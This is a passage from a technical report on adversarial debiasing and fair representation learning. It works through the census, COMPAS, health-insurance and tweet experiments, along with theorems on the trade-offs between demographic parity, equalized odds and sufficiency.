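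This part of the proof holds for any kind of model, but it assumes the best possible adversary. A weaker adversary gives a weaker guarantee. Zhang and colleagues point out that a linear adversary can rule out only linear (straight-line) relationships. For example, a model could give every man a score of 0.5, half the women a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1. The average score is the same for both sexes, so a linear adversary could not use the scores to predict sex, yet a cut-off of 0.7 would select half the women and no men.

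A separate proof addresses whether training will fool the adversary at all. It assumes that both models converge, and that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. Roughly, this means each model has a single optimum, with no lesser ones where training could get stuck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most uses of neural networks do not meet these assumptions. For a neural network, the theory therefore describes a successful result without guaranteeing that training will reach it, so an engineer has to measure the error rates afterward. The guarantee also covers only the information the adversary receives. If the adversary receives the final prediction rather than the network's internal representation, that representation can still encode sex.

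### Why sufficiency is missing

The method has no setting for sufficiency, because sufficiency reverses the roles that the prediction and the outcome play in separation. Separation limits what the prediction adds to a guess about the group once the outcome is known, while sufficiency limits what the outcome adds once the prediction is known. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, the guide to a current open-source version, also lists only demographic parity and equalized odds as constraints.

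An engineer could test for sufficiency with two adversaries, one given only *Ŷ* and one given both *Ŷ* and *Y*. The criterion holds if the second does no better than the first. But making the second adversary's guesses worse is how the method enforces separation. The alternative is to improve the first adversary's guesses, which means putting more information about the group into the prediction. The target, *H*(*A* | *Ŷ*), would also change every time the predictor does, whereas *H*(*A*) and *H*(*A* | *Y*) are fixed by the data.

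### A toy example with a negative weight

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1, with equal probability, and has a hidden quality that averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The model receives the person's group, *r*, and a noisy measurement, *u*, of the quality. It predicts whether a second noisy measurement of the quality will be above zero, as it is for 50% of group 0 and 76% of group 1.

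An ordinary logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, learned weights of about 0.7 for *u* and 0.7 for *r*. The equal weights make sense, because the best estimate of someone's hidden quality lies halfway between the noisy measurement and the group average. After training with an adversary for demographic parity, the weighted sum became roughly

0.6*u* − 0.6*r* + 0.6.

The weight on the protected attribute is now negative. On average, *u* is one unit higher in group 1, so subtracting *r* cancels the difference, and *u* − *r* has the same distribution in both groups. With a cut-off of 50%, the ordinary model labels 50% of group 0 and 92% of group 1 positive, whereas the debiased model labels 76% of each group positive.

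After debiasing, someone in group 1 needs a higher measurement than someone in group 0 to get the same score. With *u* = 1, the model gives a member of group 0 a 77% chance and a member of group 1 a 65% chance, although the true chances are about 66% and 79%. So the model actively uses the protected attribute. If the engineer had withheld *r*, a logistic regression could have reached demographic parity only by ignoring *u* as well and giving everyone the same score.

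The method also works when the protected attribute is a quantity. Zhang and colleagues applied it to word analogies, where the attribute was a word's position on a scale from male to female. Before debiasing, the top completions of "he is to she as doctor is to ..." were nurse, nanny and fiancée. Afterward they were nurse, obstetrician and pediatrician. "Nurse" remained on the list because it was already the nearest neighbor of "doctor" in those word representations.

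### Income predictions before and after debiasing

For the census test, Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression twice, once without an adversary and once with one for equalized odds. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5% with the adversary. The table gives their counts and error rates for the test set. The selection rates and positive predictive values were calculated from those counts for this report, since Zhang and colleagues did not report them.

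| | Women, ordinary | Women, debiased | Men, ordinary | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, labeled high | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| High income, labeled low | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| Low income, labeled high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| Low income, labeled low | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
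| Selection rate | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 73% | 51% | 75% | 78% |

As intended, debiasing reduced the gap between men and women in false positive rates from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and in false negative rates from 8.2 points to 1.1. It also left the adversary little to learn. Men made up 85% of the low earners whom the ordinary model labeled high earners, but only 63% of those the debiased model mislabeled, close to their 61% share of all low earners.

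Zhang and colleagues report that neither remaining gap is statistically significant. For the false negative rates, this is weaker evidence of equal rates than it sounds, because the test set contains only 590 women with high incomes. The data are also consistent with a true gap of 5 points to women's disadvantage or 3 points to their advantage.

The gap in false negative rates closed almost entirely because the debiased model missed more high-earning men. It recognized 222 fewer of them than the ordinary model did, and only two more high-earning women. It also wrongly labeled 193 more low-earning women as high earners. The debiased model had become worse at telling high-earning women from other women. A lower cut-off for women cannot explain these results, because it would also have caught many more high-earning women. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 89.4% for women and from 82.6% to 82.1% for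 men, so most of the overall increase in mistakes was in predictions about women.

### What happened to the other criteria

The gap in selection rates fell from 17 points to 10, although the adversary did not target it. It could not have fallen much further while error rates were equal for men and women. Their base rates differ by 19 points, so a model this accurate with equal error rates would still have a selection gap of just over 9 points. Women were still 54% as likely as men to get the "high income" label, well below the four-fifths ratio that American regulators use as a rule of thumb.

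Debiasing widened the gap between the predictive values for women and men. Before debiasing, a "high income" label was right for 73% of the women who received it and 75% of the men. Afterward, it was right for 51% of the women and 78% of the men. Chouldechova's identity makes a gap of about this size unavoidable once the error rates are equal. The ordinary model did not fully satisfy sufficiency either, since 5% of the women and 15% of the men it labeled "low income" had high incomes, but it came much closer than the debiased model.

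A lender that used the debiased model would eventually find that the label was wrong for about half of the women who received it. The lender would then have a financial reason to discount the label for women, which would bring sex back into the decision. Reporting only that the model achieves equalized odds and loses 1.5 points of accuracy leaves out this problem.

Reducing the gap in selection rates can reverse the gap in true positive rates. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) studies a different kind of training on Adult, designed to withstand deliberately altered inputs, and adds a limit on the gap in selection rates. For logistic regression, the limit cut that gap from about 19 points to about 9. Without the limit, the gap in true positive rates was 13 to 21 points and favored the same group in all three runs. With the limit, it was smaller in every run but favored the other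 group in two of the three.

### Why training often goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues had to tune the training to get their published result. At first, it got stuck in poor solutions, often closer to demographic parity than to the equalized odds they wanted. They got better results by raising α in proportion to the square root of the step count while shrinking the predictor's step size even faster. They call the method "often touchy" and warn that it diverges quickly when the settings are badly chosen.

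Later users have had similar trouble. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) includes a rerun of adversarial debiasing on Adult, with an average accuracy of 81.6% and a gap in selection rates of 16.3 points, plus or minus 7.5. A simple penalty on differences in selection rates reduced that gap to 1.3 points with slightly better accuracy, but left a gap of 20 points on a measure based on error rates. Because the rerun was a baseline for a rival method, there was little reason to tune it for long. It is therefore better evidence of what a hurried user can expect from adversarial debiasing than of the best the method can do.

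Some of the variation affects other fairness methods too. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) reviews evidence that changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, can noticeably change how fair a model is. A researcher can therefore make almost any method look good by reporting only the best run. For adversarial training, Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* advises users to train slowly, keep the two losses balanced and watch accuracy on held-out data.

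### Recidivism scores with an adversary

Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, applied a simplified version to the Broward County records behind the COMPAS dispute. They dropped the projection, so the predictor minimized its own loss minus α times the adversary's, with α set to 1. They trained on 8,230 Black and white defendants and tested on 2,213. The adversary received the final score because attaching it to a hidden layer was less stable and needed more tuning. The model they chose to report used the demographic parity adversary, which was not given whether the defendant had reoffended.

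| | COMPAS | Ordinary network | Debiased network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in share labeled high-risk | 18 points | 21 points | 2 points |
| Gap in false negative rates | 22 points | 27 points | 2 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 17 points | 15 points | 1 point |
| Accuracy | 68% | 70% | 70% |

Another measure of accuracy, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, fell from 0.72 without the adversary to 0.70 with it, compared with 0.66 for COMPAS. The ordinary network relied mostly on age, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, while the debiased one used a wider range of inputs. Several earlier methods had achieved similarly small error gaps with accuracy of 65% or 66%, but where those papers reported an ordinary model for comparison, that model was also less accurate than the ordinary network here.

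The table is consistent with the theorem that independence and separation cannot both hold when base rates differ, because here they only nearly hold. They can come this close because recidivism is hard to predict. If a model is right about 70% of the time and roughly half the defendants reoffend, its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by about 40 points. With the 12-point difference in base rates that ProPublica found, equal error rates then require a selection gap of only about 5 points, and small departures from equal error rates can reduce it further. A more accurate predictor could not have nearly satisfied both criteria.

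As the theorems would suggest, the debiased model was less well calibrated than COMPAS. Wadsworth and colleagues found that the same score meant slightly different risks for Black and white defendants, especially near the 50% cut-off. They accepted this trade-off because, in their view, Black defendants are more likely to be jailed for the same behavior and should not receive harsher predictions because of that bias. This is a reason to distrust the recorded outcome, so it supports independence better than it supports equal error rates.

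### Prices, treatments and satellite images

Recent work mostly keeps the adversary but no longer relies on it alone. In *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a network to set a separate price for each member of a Slovak social network, with an adversary that guessed gender from the pricing network's representation. Because adversarial training may fail to converge, and a retailer could then break the law, they added a direct penalty on the difference between men's and women's average prices. In tests with simulated demand, that difference stayed between 0.14 and 0.43, under a limit of 0.5, and average profit per customer was well above what a single price would earn. A model had to meet the limit to be selected, so staying under it is partly a result of the selection.

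Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, use nearly the same design to choose among several treatments, and they define fairness as independence. In one test, a retailer chose among three email campaigns, and the protected attribute was whether the customer had bought women's merchandise. Under the best-performing ordinary rule, about half of one group would have needed a different campaign for the two groups to receive the same mix. The debiased rule cut this share to 5%, while the expected share of customers who visited the website fell only from 18.4% to 18.3%. Fairness improved as the adversary's weight rose to 0.05 and generally got worse beyond that, possibly because training became less stable.

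The other two tests were medical. One concerned a heart procedure for critically ill patients, with type of insurance as the protected attribute. Independence is harder to defend there than in marketing. If privately insured patients are less likely to need the procedure, performing it equally often in both groups means either withholding it from some patients who would benefit or giving it to some who would not.

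Another way to deal with instability is to adjust the adversary's weight during training. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026) do this in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, using applications to the University of California, Irvine, to try to reduce socioeconomic bias in admissions. After each pass through the data, their program compares the two groups' selection rates. It raises the weight if the ratio of the rates is below the target and lowers it if the ratio is above, always within fixed limits. This saves the engineer a long search for one good value.

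*Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (Sanford, Ayers and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a problem unrelated to discrimination. The researchers wanted to measure how forest cover in Africa changes with distance from roads, using a model that recognizes forest in satellite images. If the model's errors depend on distance from a road, the estimate will be wrong even if the model is accurate on average. Their adversary therefore uses the model's errors to predict distance from a road. The ordinary model overstated how much less forest there was near roads, while the debiased model recovered the relationship found in hand-labeled images.

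An adversary that takes the model's errors as input enforces a different condition from the three settings of 2018. With a yes-or-no attribute, errors that are uncorrelated with the attribute have the same average in both groups. A score calibrated within each group always has this property, since its average error is zero in both. Sanford and colleagues' version therefore enforces a small part of sufficiency. This is enough for a researcher who needs correct group averages, but far too little to make each score mean the same thing in both groups.

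The choice of α also mattered here. The bias remained if α was too low, but if it was too high, the model could satisfy the adversary with useless predictions, as a coin flip would. A larger α made the forest predictions less accurate with a logistic regression but more accurate with a deeper network, apparently because the adversary made the network less likely to memorize its training data. Sanford and colleagues caution that a single run does not always give good results, and that a researcher will sometimes do better with the ordinary model or with the hand-labeled images alone.

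## Health insurance records: representations meant to be fair for every later use

A health insurer may share its records with companies that want to build their own predictive models, and it can't supervise them all. It wouldn't need to if it could first turn the records into a representation from which nobody could build an unfair model.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, tried to produce such a representation by training an encoder, a predictor, an adversary and a decoder together. The decoder reconstructs the original record from the representation. The decoder and predictor keep the representation useful. Without them, the encoder could defeat the adversary by giving everyone the same numbers.

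Edwards and Storkey hoped that one party could take responsibility for fairness and another for accuracy, and that the same representation would serve several tasks. They used independence as their fairness criterion and tested the method on the Adult census data and on American hospital records, where the task was to predict readmission and the protected attribute was race. On both, it usually balanced accuracy against the selection gap better than an earlier method that sorted people into clusters. But they tested the predictor only on the task it was trained for, so they did not test whether the representation could be reused for other tasks.

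### A data owner and two kinds of vendor

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, tested the reuse of representations with a method called LAFTR. They imagine a data owner who sells representations to a vendor of predictions. The vendor may be indifferent, caring only about accuracy, or adversarial, wanting to discriminate. During training, a classifier stands in for the indifferent vendor and an adversary for the adversarial one.

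The training objective is

α × classification loss + β × reconstruction loss + γ × adversary's score.

Training adjusts the encoder, classifier and decoder to lower this total, and the adversary to raise it. For demographic parity, the adversary's score is the share of group 0 it identifies correctly, plus the share of group 1 it identifies correctly, minus 1. Blind guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. Both groups count equally, so always guessing the larger one also scores 0.

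This score limits how unfair any model later built on the representation can be. Suppose a vendor builds a model that selects 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. An adversary could copy that model, guessing "group 0" for everyone the model selects and "group 1" for everyone else. The adversary would be right about 50% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, for a score of 0.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the model's selection gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as high as this copy. So if the best possible score is 0.05, no model built on the representation alone can have a selection gap above 5 percentage points, whatever it predicts.

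For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, and its scores within the two outcome classes are added. The best possible total then limits the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. But this guarantee covers only the outcome the adversary received, so a representation that gives equal error rates for predicting death could still give very unequal ones for predicting arthritis.

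LAFTR's adversary takes the representation itself as input, whereas the adversary in Zhang and colleagues' census test received only the final prediction. An adversary limited to the prediction gives no protection against a vendor who discards the predictor and trains a new one on the layer beneath it. Both of LAFTR's guarantees still depend on a strong adversary, because a weak one would lead the owner to underestimate how unfair a vendor could be.

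### Ten medical conditions

The Heritage Health data set contains insurance claims and physician records for more than 60,000 patients. Madras and colleagues made age the protected attribute, split at 70. Their training outcome was whether a patient's Charlson Index was zero or above zero. The index estimates a patient's risk of dying in the next several years from the patient's other illnesses. They gave the adversary this outcome because they aimed for equalized odds. They set α to 0 because it worked better in practice, so only the decoder kept the representation useful.

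They then froze the encoder and trained an ordinary network on its output for each of ten new tasks. Each task was to predict whether a patient had filed a claim that year for a certain category of conditions, and base rates ranged from 9% to 60% across the tasks. The encoder had not been trained on these labels, and the new networks had no fairness penalty, as if a vendor indifferent to fairness had built them.

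The table compares LAFTR with a network trained directly on the records and with three other representations. The second column gives the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates, averaged over the ten tasks in Madras and colleagues' results. The third column gives the accuracy of an attacker that predicts whether a patient is over 70.

| Later networks trained on | Average sum of error-rate gaps | Attacker's accuracy |
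|---|---|---|
| Original records | 26 points | |
| Ordinary representation | 24 points | 78.7% |
| Representation from a network with a fairness penalty on its output | 23 points | 78.4% |
| Representation from a network with an adversary on its output | 25 points | 78.6–78.7% |
| LAFTR | 16 points | 76.1% |

LAFTR was the fairest of the five on seven tasks and only slightly less accurate than the others. Madras and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20% over the original records, but their task-by-task figures average closer to 40%. Making only the output fair hardly helped the later networks, which supports the decision to attach the adversary to the representation.

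However, large gaps remained on some tasks. For a category coded METAB3, the sum fell only from 51 points to 44. An insurer could not honestly tell its customers that every model built on this representation would be fair. The attacker's accuracy was also slightly above the 74% it would get by always guessing the larger age group. This may not be a failure, because equalized odds allows a representation to reveal age to the extent that the Charlson Index does.

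All ten tasks concerned medical claims by patients from the same data set, so they were probably related to the outcome used in training. The experiment is good evidence that some fairness carries over to similar tasks, but much weaker evidence about unrelated tasks or different populations.

### The price of equal selection

Demographic parity is the easier of LAFTR's two guarantees to pass on to later users because it doesn't depend on the outcome they predict. But Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a model satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

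The proof is short. A model can select more or fewer people than there are actual positives only by making mistakes, and each mistake changes the number selected by one. In any group, therefore, the distance between the selection rate and the base rate is at most the error rate. Write *p*₀ and *p*₁ for the base rates, *e*₀ and *e*₁ for the error rates, and *s* for the selection rate, which demographic parity makes equal in both groups. Then

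|*p*₀ − *p*₁| ≤ |*p*₀ − *s*| + |*s* − *p*₁| ≤ *e*₀ + *e*₁.

Suppose 50% of a lender's blue applicants would repay, but only 20% of its green applicants would. If the lender approves 35 of every 100 people in each group, it must refuse at least 15 blue applicants who would repay and approve at least 15 green applicants who would not. If it approves 50 in each group, all 30 unavoidable mistakes are in the green group, and if it approves 20, they are all in the blue group. As long as it approves both groups at the same rate, at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more.

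When the selection rates are only roughly equal, the same argument shows that the error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the selection gap.

On the Adult test set from the census experiment, the base-rate gap between men and women is 0.191. The model trained without an adversary had error rates of 7.1% for women and 17.4% for men, which sum to 0.245. Because this sum already exceeds the gap, the bound alone does not require any loss of accuracy. Demographic parity may still reduce accuracy, because a model with imperfect information will often add or drop the wrong people when it equalizes selection rates, but the theorem does not quantify that loss.

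Zhao and Gordon measured the cost on a slightly smaller version of Adult, with an adversary attached to the last hidden layer.

| Adversary's weight | Selection gap | Sum of error rates | Least sum the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

Most of the selection gap disappeared while the sum of the error rates rose by only 0.02. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 increased the errors far more and barely reduced the gap further. The errors were well above the theoretical bound at every setting, though Zhao and Gordon regard their rise as confirmation of the theory. The theorem doesn't account for the large increase in the last step, since nearly the same gap was possible with much lower errors.

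They also proved that the groups' error rates will be similar if the representation has the same distribution in both groups, the outcome is nearly predictable, and the best decision rule is about the same for both groups. The Adult dataset evidently doesn't meet these conditions, because the difference between men's and women's error rates fell only from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 at the highest weight.

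### One adversary for each outcome

A second paper, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019), used equalized odds as its criterion instead. It trained the encoder against two adversaries, one for people with the positive outcome and one for those with the negative outcome. The encoder must make the groups look alike within each outcome class, but it can let them differ overall. This removes the minimum loss of accuracy, because equalized odds allows a selection gap as large as the base-rate gap, and a perfect predictor satisfies it.

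They also changed the main loss so that false positive and false negative rates count equally, however rare positives are. Their aim was to give both groups the same overall accuracy as well. When the error rates for each outcome are equal across groups, the groups' overall error rates differ by

base-rate gap × |FPR − FNR|,

where FNR is the false negative rate. The debiased census model from 2018 illustrates the formula. Its false positive rate was about 7% and its false negative rate about 44%, so the formula gives a difference of 0.191 × 0.37, or 7 points. The model was in fact 7.3 points less accurate for men than for women. A loss that counts both kinds of error equally discourages such a lopsided model.

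On the Adult data, the other methods left a gap of about 12 points between men's and women's error rates. The new method almost closed it at the highest adversary weight, but made more mistakes overall. Only a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so giving them half the weight in the loss leads to many false positives. On the COMPAS data, where 47% of defendants reoffended, the new method lost less accuracy than the other debiasing methods.

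Training these two adversaries requires the outcome labels, so the method suits an insurer that knows what its customers will predict. It offers no guarantee for an unknown task.

### No finite checklist is enough

An owner who tests a representation against a list of fairness criteria before releasing it cannot rule out every violation, however long the list. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves this for criteria that compare the average of some quantity between two groups, such as equal selection rates. If the groups' data differ at all, then for any finite list of such criteria that the data satisfy, there is another that they violate.

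Suppose incomes take only three values. In one group, 30% of people earn nothing, 40% earn $50,000 and 30% earn $100,000. In the other, the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. Average income is $50,000 in both, so the groups pass a test that compares averages. But a rule that lends only to people who earn more than $75,000 would select 30% of the first group and 40% of the second. The owner could add that rule to the list, but with a fourth income level, two groups could pass both tests and still have different income distributions.

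In general, a list of *m* criteria, together with the requirement that the shares add up to 100%, imposes *m* + 1 linear conditions. If the population contains at least *m* + 2 types of people, the shares can always be changed without affecting any criterion on the list.

This idea of fairness is strict because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible violation. Some differences have no bearing on a loan or a diagnosis, and Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application. The theorem also doesn't prevent checking a single yes-or-no decision, where two equalities are enough to establish separation. It is more of a problem for an owner who wants to rule out unfairness in every model anyone might build.

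A longer list of criteria does leave less room for differences. Matsui Smola and Smola worked out which criteria do best in the worst case and applied them to Adult, COMPAS and California income data. A squared measure of the difference between the groups fell to a tenth after 12 criteria on Adult, 2 on COMPAS and 30 on the California data. However, these criteria are abstract combinations of inputs that few auditors would think of.

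### How much unfairness a useful model must allow

The pairwise conflicts from the COMPAS dispute also apply to whole representations. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that if base rates differ, a representation that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the outcome.

This follows from applying the formula for the selection gap under equal error rates to every pattern in the representation. Independence requires each pattern to be equally common in both groups. Under separation, that is possible only if the pattern is equally common among actual positives and actual negatives. A representation made up of such patterns is useless for prediction.

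In their abstract, Matsui Smola and Smola make the stronger claim that features without group information also have no predictive signal. That is true only for an owner who insists on both criteria. In Zhang and colleagues' toy example, subtracting the group from a noisy measurement gave both groups the same distribution of scores, and the scores still predicted the outcome.

For approximate fairness, Matsui Smola and Smola derived a limit that applies to any yes-or-no decision:

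selection gap + larger error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR).

The larger error-rate gap is the gap in true positive rates (TPR) or the gap in false positive rates (FPR), whichever is bigger. TPR − FPR measures how well the model separates positives from negatives and can be taken from either group.

The limit follows from the formula for equal error rates. A group's selection rate is a weighted average of its true and false positive rates, so replacing group A's two rates with group B's would change group A's selection rate by at most the larger error-rate gap. The groups would then have equal error rates, and their selection rates would differ by exactly the base-rate gap times TPR − FPR. The actual selection gap can therefore be smaller than that figure by at most the larger error-rate gap.

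The counts from the 2018 census test show how close a real model can come to the limit. The last row uses the men's TPR − FPR, which gives the higher minimum for both models.

| | Ordinary model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gap | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Larger error-rate gap | 0.082 | 0.011 |
| Sum | 0.254 | 0.111 |
| Least sum the limit allows | 0.103 | 0.095 |

By this measure, the ordinary model was 0.151 above its minimum and the debiased model only 0.017 above. The adversary removed about nine-tenths of the unfairness that could be removed without making predictions worse. Reducing the sum much further would make the model worse at telling high earners from low earners. This measure leaves out sufficiency, which debiasing made worse.

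### Adversarial encoders against the limit

Matsui Smola and Smola also trained three kinds of fair encoder, including adversarial encoders like Edwards and Storkey's, on Adult, COMPAS and the California data. The base-rate gaps were 0.199 between men and women in Adult, 0.132 between Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and 0.086 between white and non-white Californians. For each encoder, they tried a range of fairness weights, trained a logistic regression on each resulting representation and applied a 50% cut-off.

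All the results satisfied the limit, as algebra guarantees, and Matsui Smola and Smola point out that this is no evidence for their theorem. It is more informative that most results were far from the limit, with gaps between the groups much larger than their predictive signal required.

The encoders probably didn't destroy much useful information. In a further test, an optimization program chose separate cut-offs for each group, picking at random among several where that helped. At the best fairness weight, the program got 95% as much signal from the adversarial representation of Adult as from the original inputs. On the other two data sets, it got about the same amount from both. The program needs to know each person's group, so this test doesn't show that the representations hid the group.

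When applied to the original inputs, the program stays close to the limit as long as it can keep error rates equal. But equalizing them worsens predictions for the group that had the better ones. On Adult, the best cut-offs gave a TPR − FPR of 0.63 in one group and 0.73 in the other, and exact separation limited both groups to 0.63.

### New tasks and new populations

A data owner who doesn't know the later task would need a representation that is fair for every task. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) call the search for one "basically a futile effort" and prove separate results for demographic parity and equalized odds.

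Demographic parity can fail when the population changes. Suppose a representation sorts blue and green loan applicants into two types, with half of each group in each type. A bank that approves only the first type satisfies demographic parity. If 60% of blue applicants and 40% of green applicants at another branch are of the first type, the same rule produces a 20-point gap in approval rates. Lechner and colleagues proved that only a model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies demographic parity after every such change. A change in the relative size of the groups does not by itself affect demographic parity, which compares the approval rates of the groups.

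A representation that allows accurate predictions may not guarantee equalized odds, even in a fixed population. Suppose it allows accurate predictions of both arthritis and injury. A vendor hired to predict injury could, through malice or carelessness, use the arthritis prediction instead. If patients over 70 have arthritis more often than younger patients with the same injury status, the vendor's injury predictions will have different error rates for the two age groups. To prevent that, the representation would have to hide arthritis, and then nobody could use it to predict arthritis. Lechner and colleagues proved that, for any two different tasks, no representation can allow accurate predictions for both and guarantee equalized odds for both, unless the groups have equal base rates on each.

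Papers that report fair representations do not contradict these theorems. Lechner and colleagues explain that the designers of those representations have access to the population in which they later measure fairness, and for equalized odds they also have the outcome labels. The theorems also concern guarantees that hold for every possible model, but an indifferent vendor has no reason to predict injury from arthritis alone. This helps explain how LAFTR could reduce the error-rate gaps on most of its ten tasks, though it cannot guarantee the same for any other task.

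A data owner could settle for approximate guarantees. *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) identifies conditions under which one representation satisfies seven group criteria exactly, but those conditions can be met only where the impossibility theorem imposes no restriction. In all other cases, the paper's method guarantees each criterion only approximately.

### A guarantee with a stated confidence

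The most practical guarantee so far covers demographic parity. The method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the data owner choose a maximum gap in selection rates between groups, such as 8 percentage points, and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, such as 10%. The limit is meant to hold for every later model and task, including a model built to discriminate.

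Their program sets aside part of the data and uses the rest to train an encoder that seems likely to meet the limit. It then trains a separate adversary to guess the protected attribute from the encoder's output. From the adversary's guesses on the reserved data, the program estimates the largest possible selection gap, with a margin for sampling error. If the estimate plus this margin is within the limit, the program releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't test a second encoder on the same reserved data, because after enough attempts a bad one would pass by luck.

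Luo and colleagues compared the program with LAFTR and five other methods on Adult, California incomes and Heritage Health, this time with gender as the protected attribute for the health records. They trained each method 20 times at each limit, accepting a 10% risk of exceeding it. Their program met the limit in at least 90% of runs and nearly always found a solution. LAFTR and several other methods sometimes met the limit on their tuning data but exceeded it on new data, especially when the limit was strict. On the health records, LAFTR exceeded the limit more often when the later task was to predict age, which was not used in its training. Earlier claims about the fairness of a representation were therefore often too optimistic, even for new people from the same population.

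The guarantee still holds when the later outcome changes, but Luo and colleagues can extend it to equalized odds only if labels for the later task are available, as Lechner and colleagues' theorem would suggest. Luo and colleagues also assume that future records come from the same population as the training data, so an insurer that moves into a new region would need to repeat the test.

Their proof also requires the best possible adversary, but in practice they use a single trained network. The margin for error covers an unlucky sample of patients, but not information about gender that the network failed to detect. A stronger attacker might find that information and build a model that exceeds the limit.

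## Tweets: what remains after the adversary is fooled

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) measured how much information about a protected attribute can survive in a representation that fools its adversary. They trained text models until the adversary did no better than chance, froze the models, and trained an attacker to predict the same attribute from the representations.

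### Emojis, mentions and a frozen encoder

Elazar and Goldberg would have preferred to study credit, insurance or hiring, but they knew of no suitable public data, so they used Twitter. One task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. They labeled each tweet using its emojis, which they deleted before training. The other was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, after they deleted the user names. Neither task has any inherent connection with race, gender or age.

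The race labels came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets, whose compilers had estimated each author's race from location and word choice. Elazar and Goldberg kept only high-confidence estimates and used African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white authors. The gender and age labels came from a much smaller source, 436 people with up to 1,000 tweets each.

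Each training set had at least 160,000 tweets and each test set 10,000. Every set was balanced, so that each group wrote half of the tweets with each task label. A tweet's sentiment therefore did not help predict its author's race, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The encoder was a small recurrent network that read a tweet word by word and turned it into 300 numbers. The adversary took those numbers as input, and gradient reversal trained the encoder against it. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and trained on the same tweets, so it had no advantage in size or data.

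| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, adversary in training | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In all four cases the adversary's accuracy ended at around 50%. For sentiment and race, the adversary scored 49.0% while the attacker reached 56.0%. Sampling error on 10,000 tweets is about half a point, too small to explain the difference. The adversary removed more than half of the leakage about race in the sentiment model, but less than a fifth of the leakage about gender.

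Even at 56% accuracy, using the attacker's guesses as decisions would select the two groups at rates 12 points apart. For mentions and race, the gap would be 26 points.

Leakage also occurs outside small experimental networks. Elazar and Goldberg tested DeepMoji, a widely used encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. An attacker recovered race from its output 84.7% of the time, slightly more often than a network they trained on the tweets solely to predict race (83.9%).

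In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg argue that zero leakage would guarantee both demographic parity and equalized odds on their balanced data. It would guarantee demographic parity, but not equalized odds. Suppose the representation is a single yes-or-no mark, given to 80% of positive tweets and 20% of negative ones in one group, and to 60% and 40% in the other. Half of each group gets the mark, so no attacker can guess the group better than chance, yet if a classifier labels marked tweets positive, its true positive rates for the two groups differ by 20 points.

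### Why the adversary's failure proves so little

Predicting the group is harder for an adversary than for an attacker of the same size, because the encoder keeps changing during the adversary's training. For example, an encoder might output +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the adversary might learn that +1 means the first group. If the next updates flip the signs, the adversary will be wrong every time, although the output still identifies the group perfectly. Once the adversary relearns the rule, the signs can flip again. Its accuracy could average 50% over many rounds without the encoder losing information about the group. An attacker trained on the frozen encoder's outputs would need only a few examples to be right every time.

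Real encoders have hundreds of numbers among which they can move information. This probably explains the tweet results, since the adversary's accuracy fluctuated around chance throughout training, yet an identical network did better afterward, which a lack of capacity cannot explain.

Elazar and Goldberg tested another explanation, that the encoder and adversary had memorized the training tweets and removed the information only from those. If so, an attacker should fail on the training tweets. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the information remained even in the encodings of tweets used to train the adversary.

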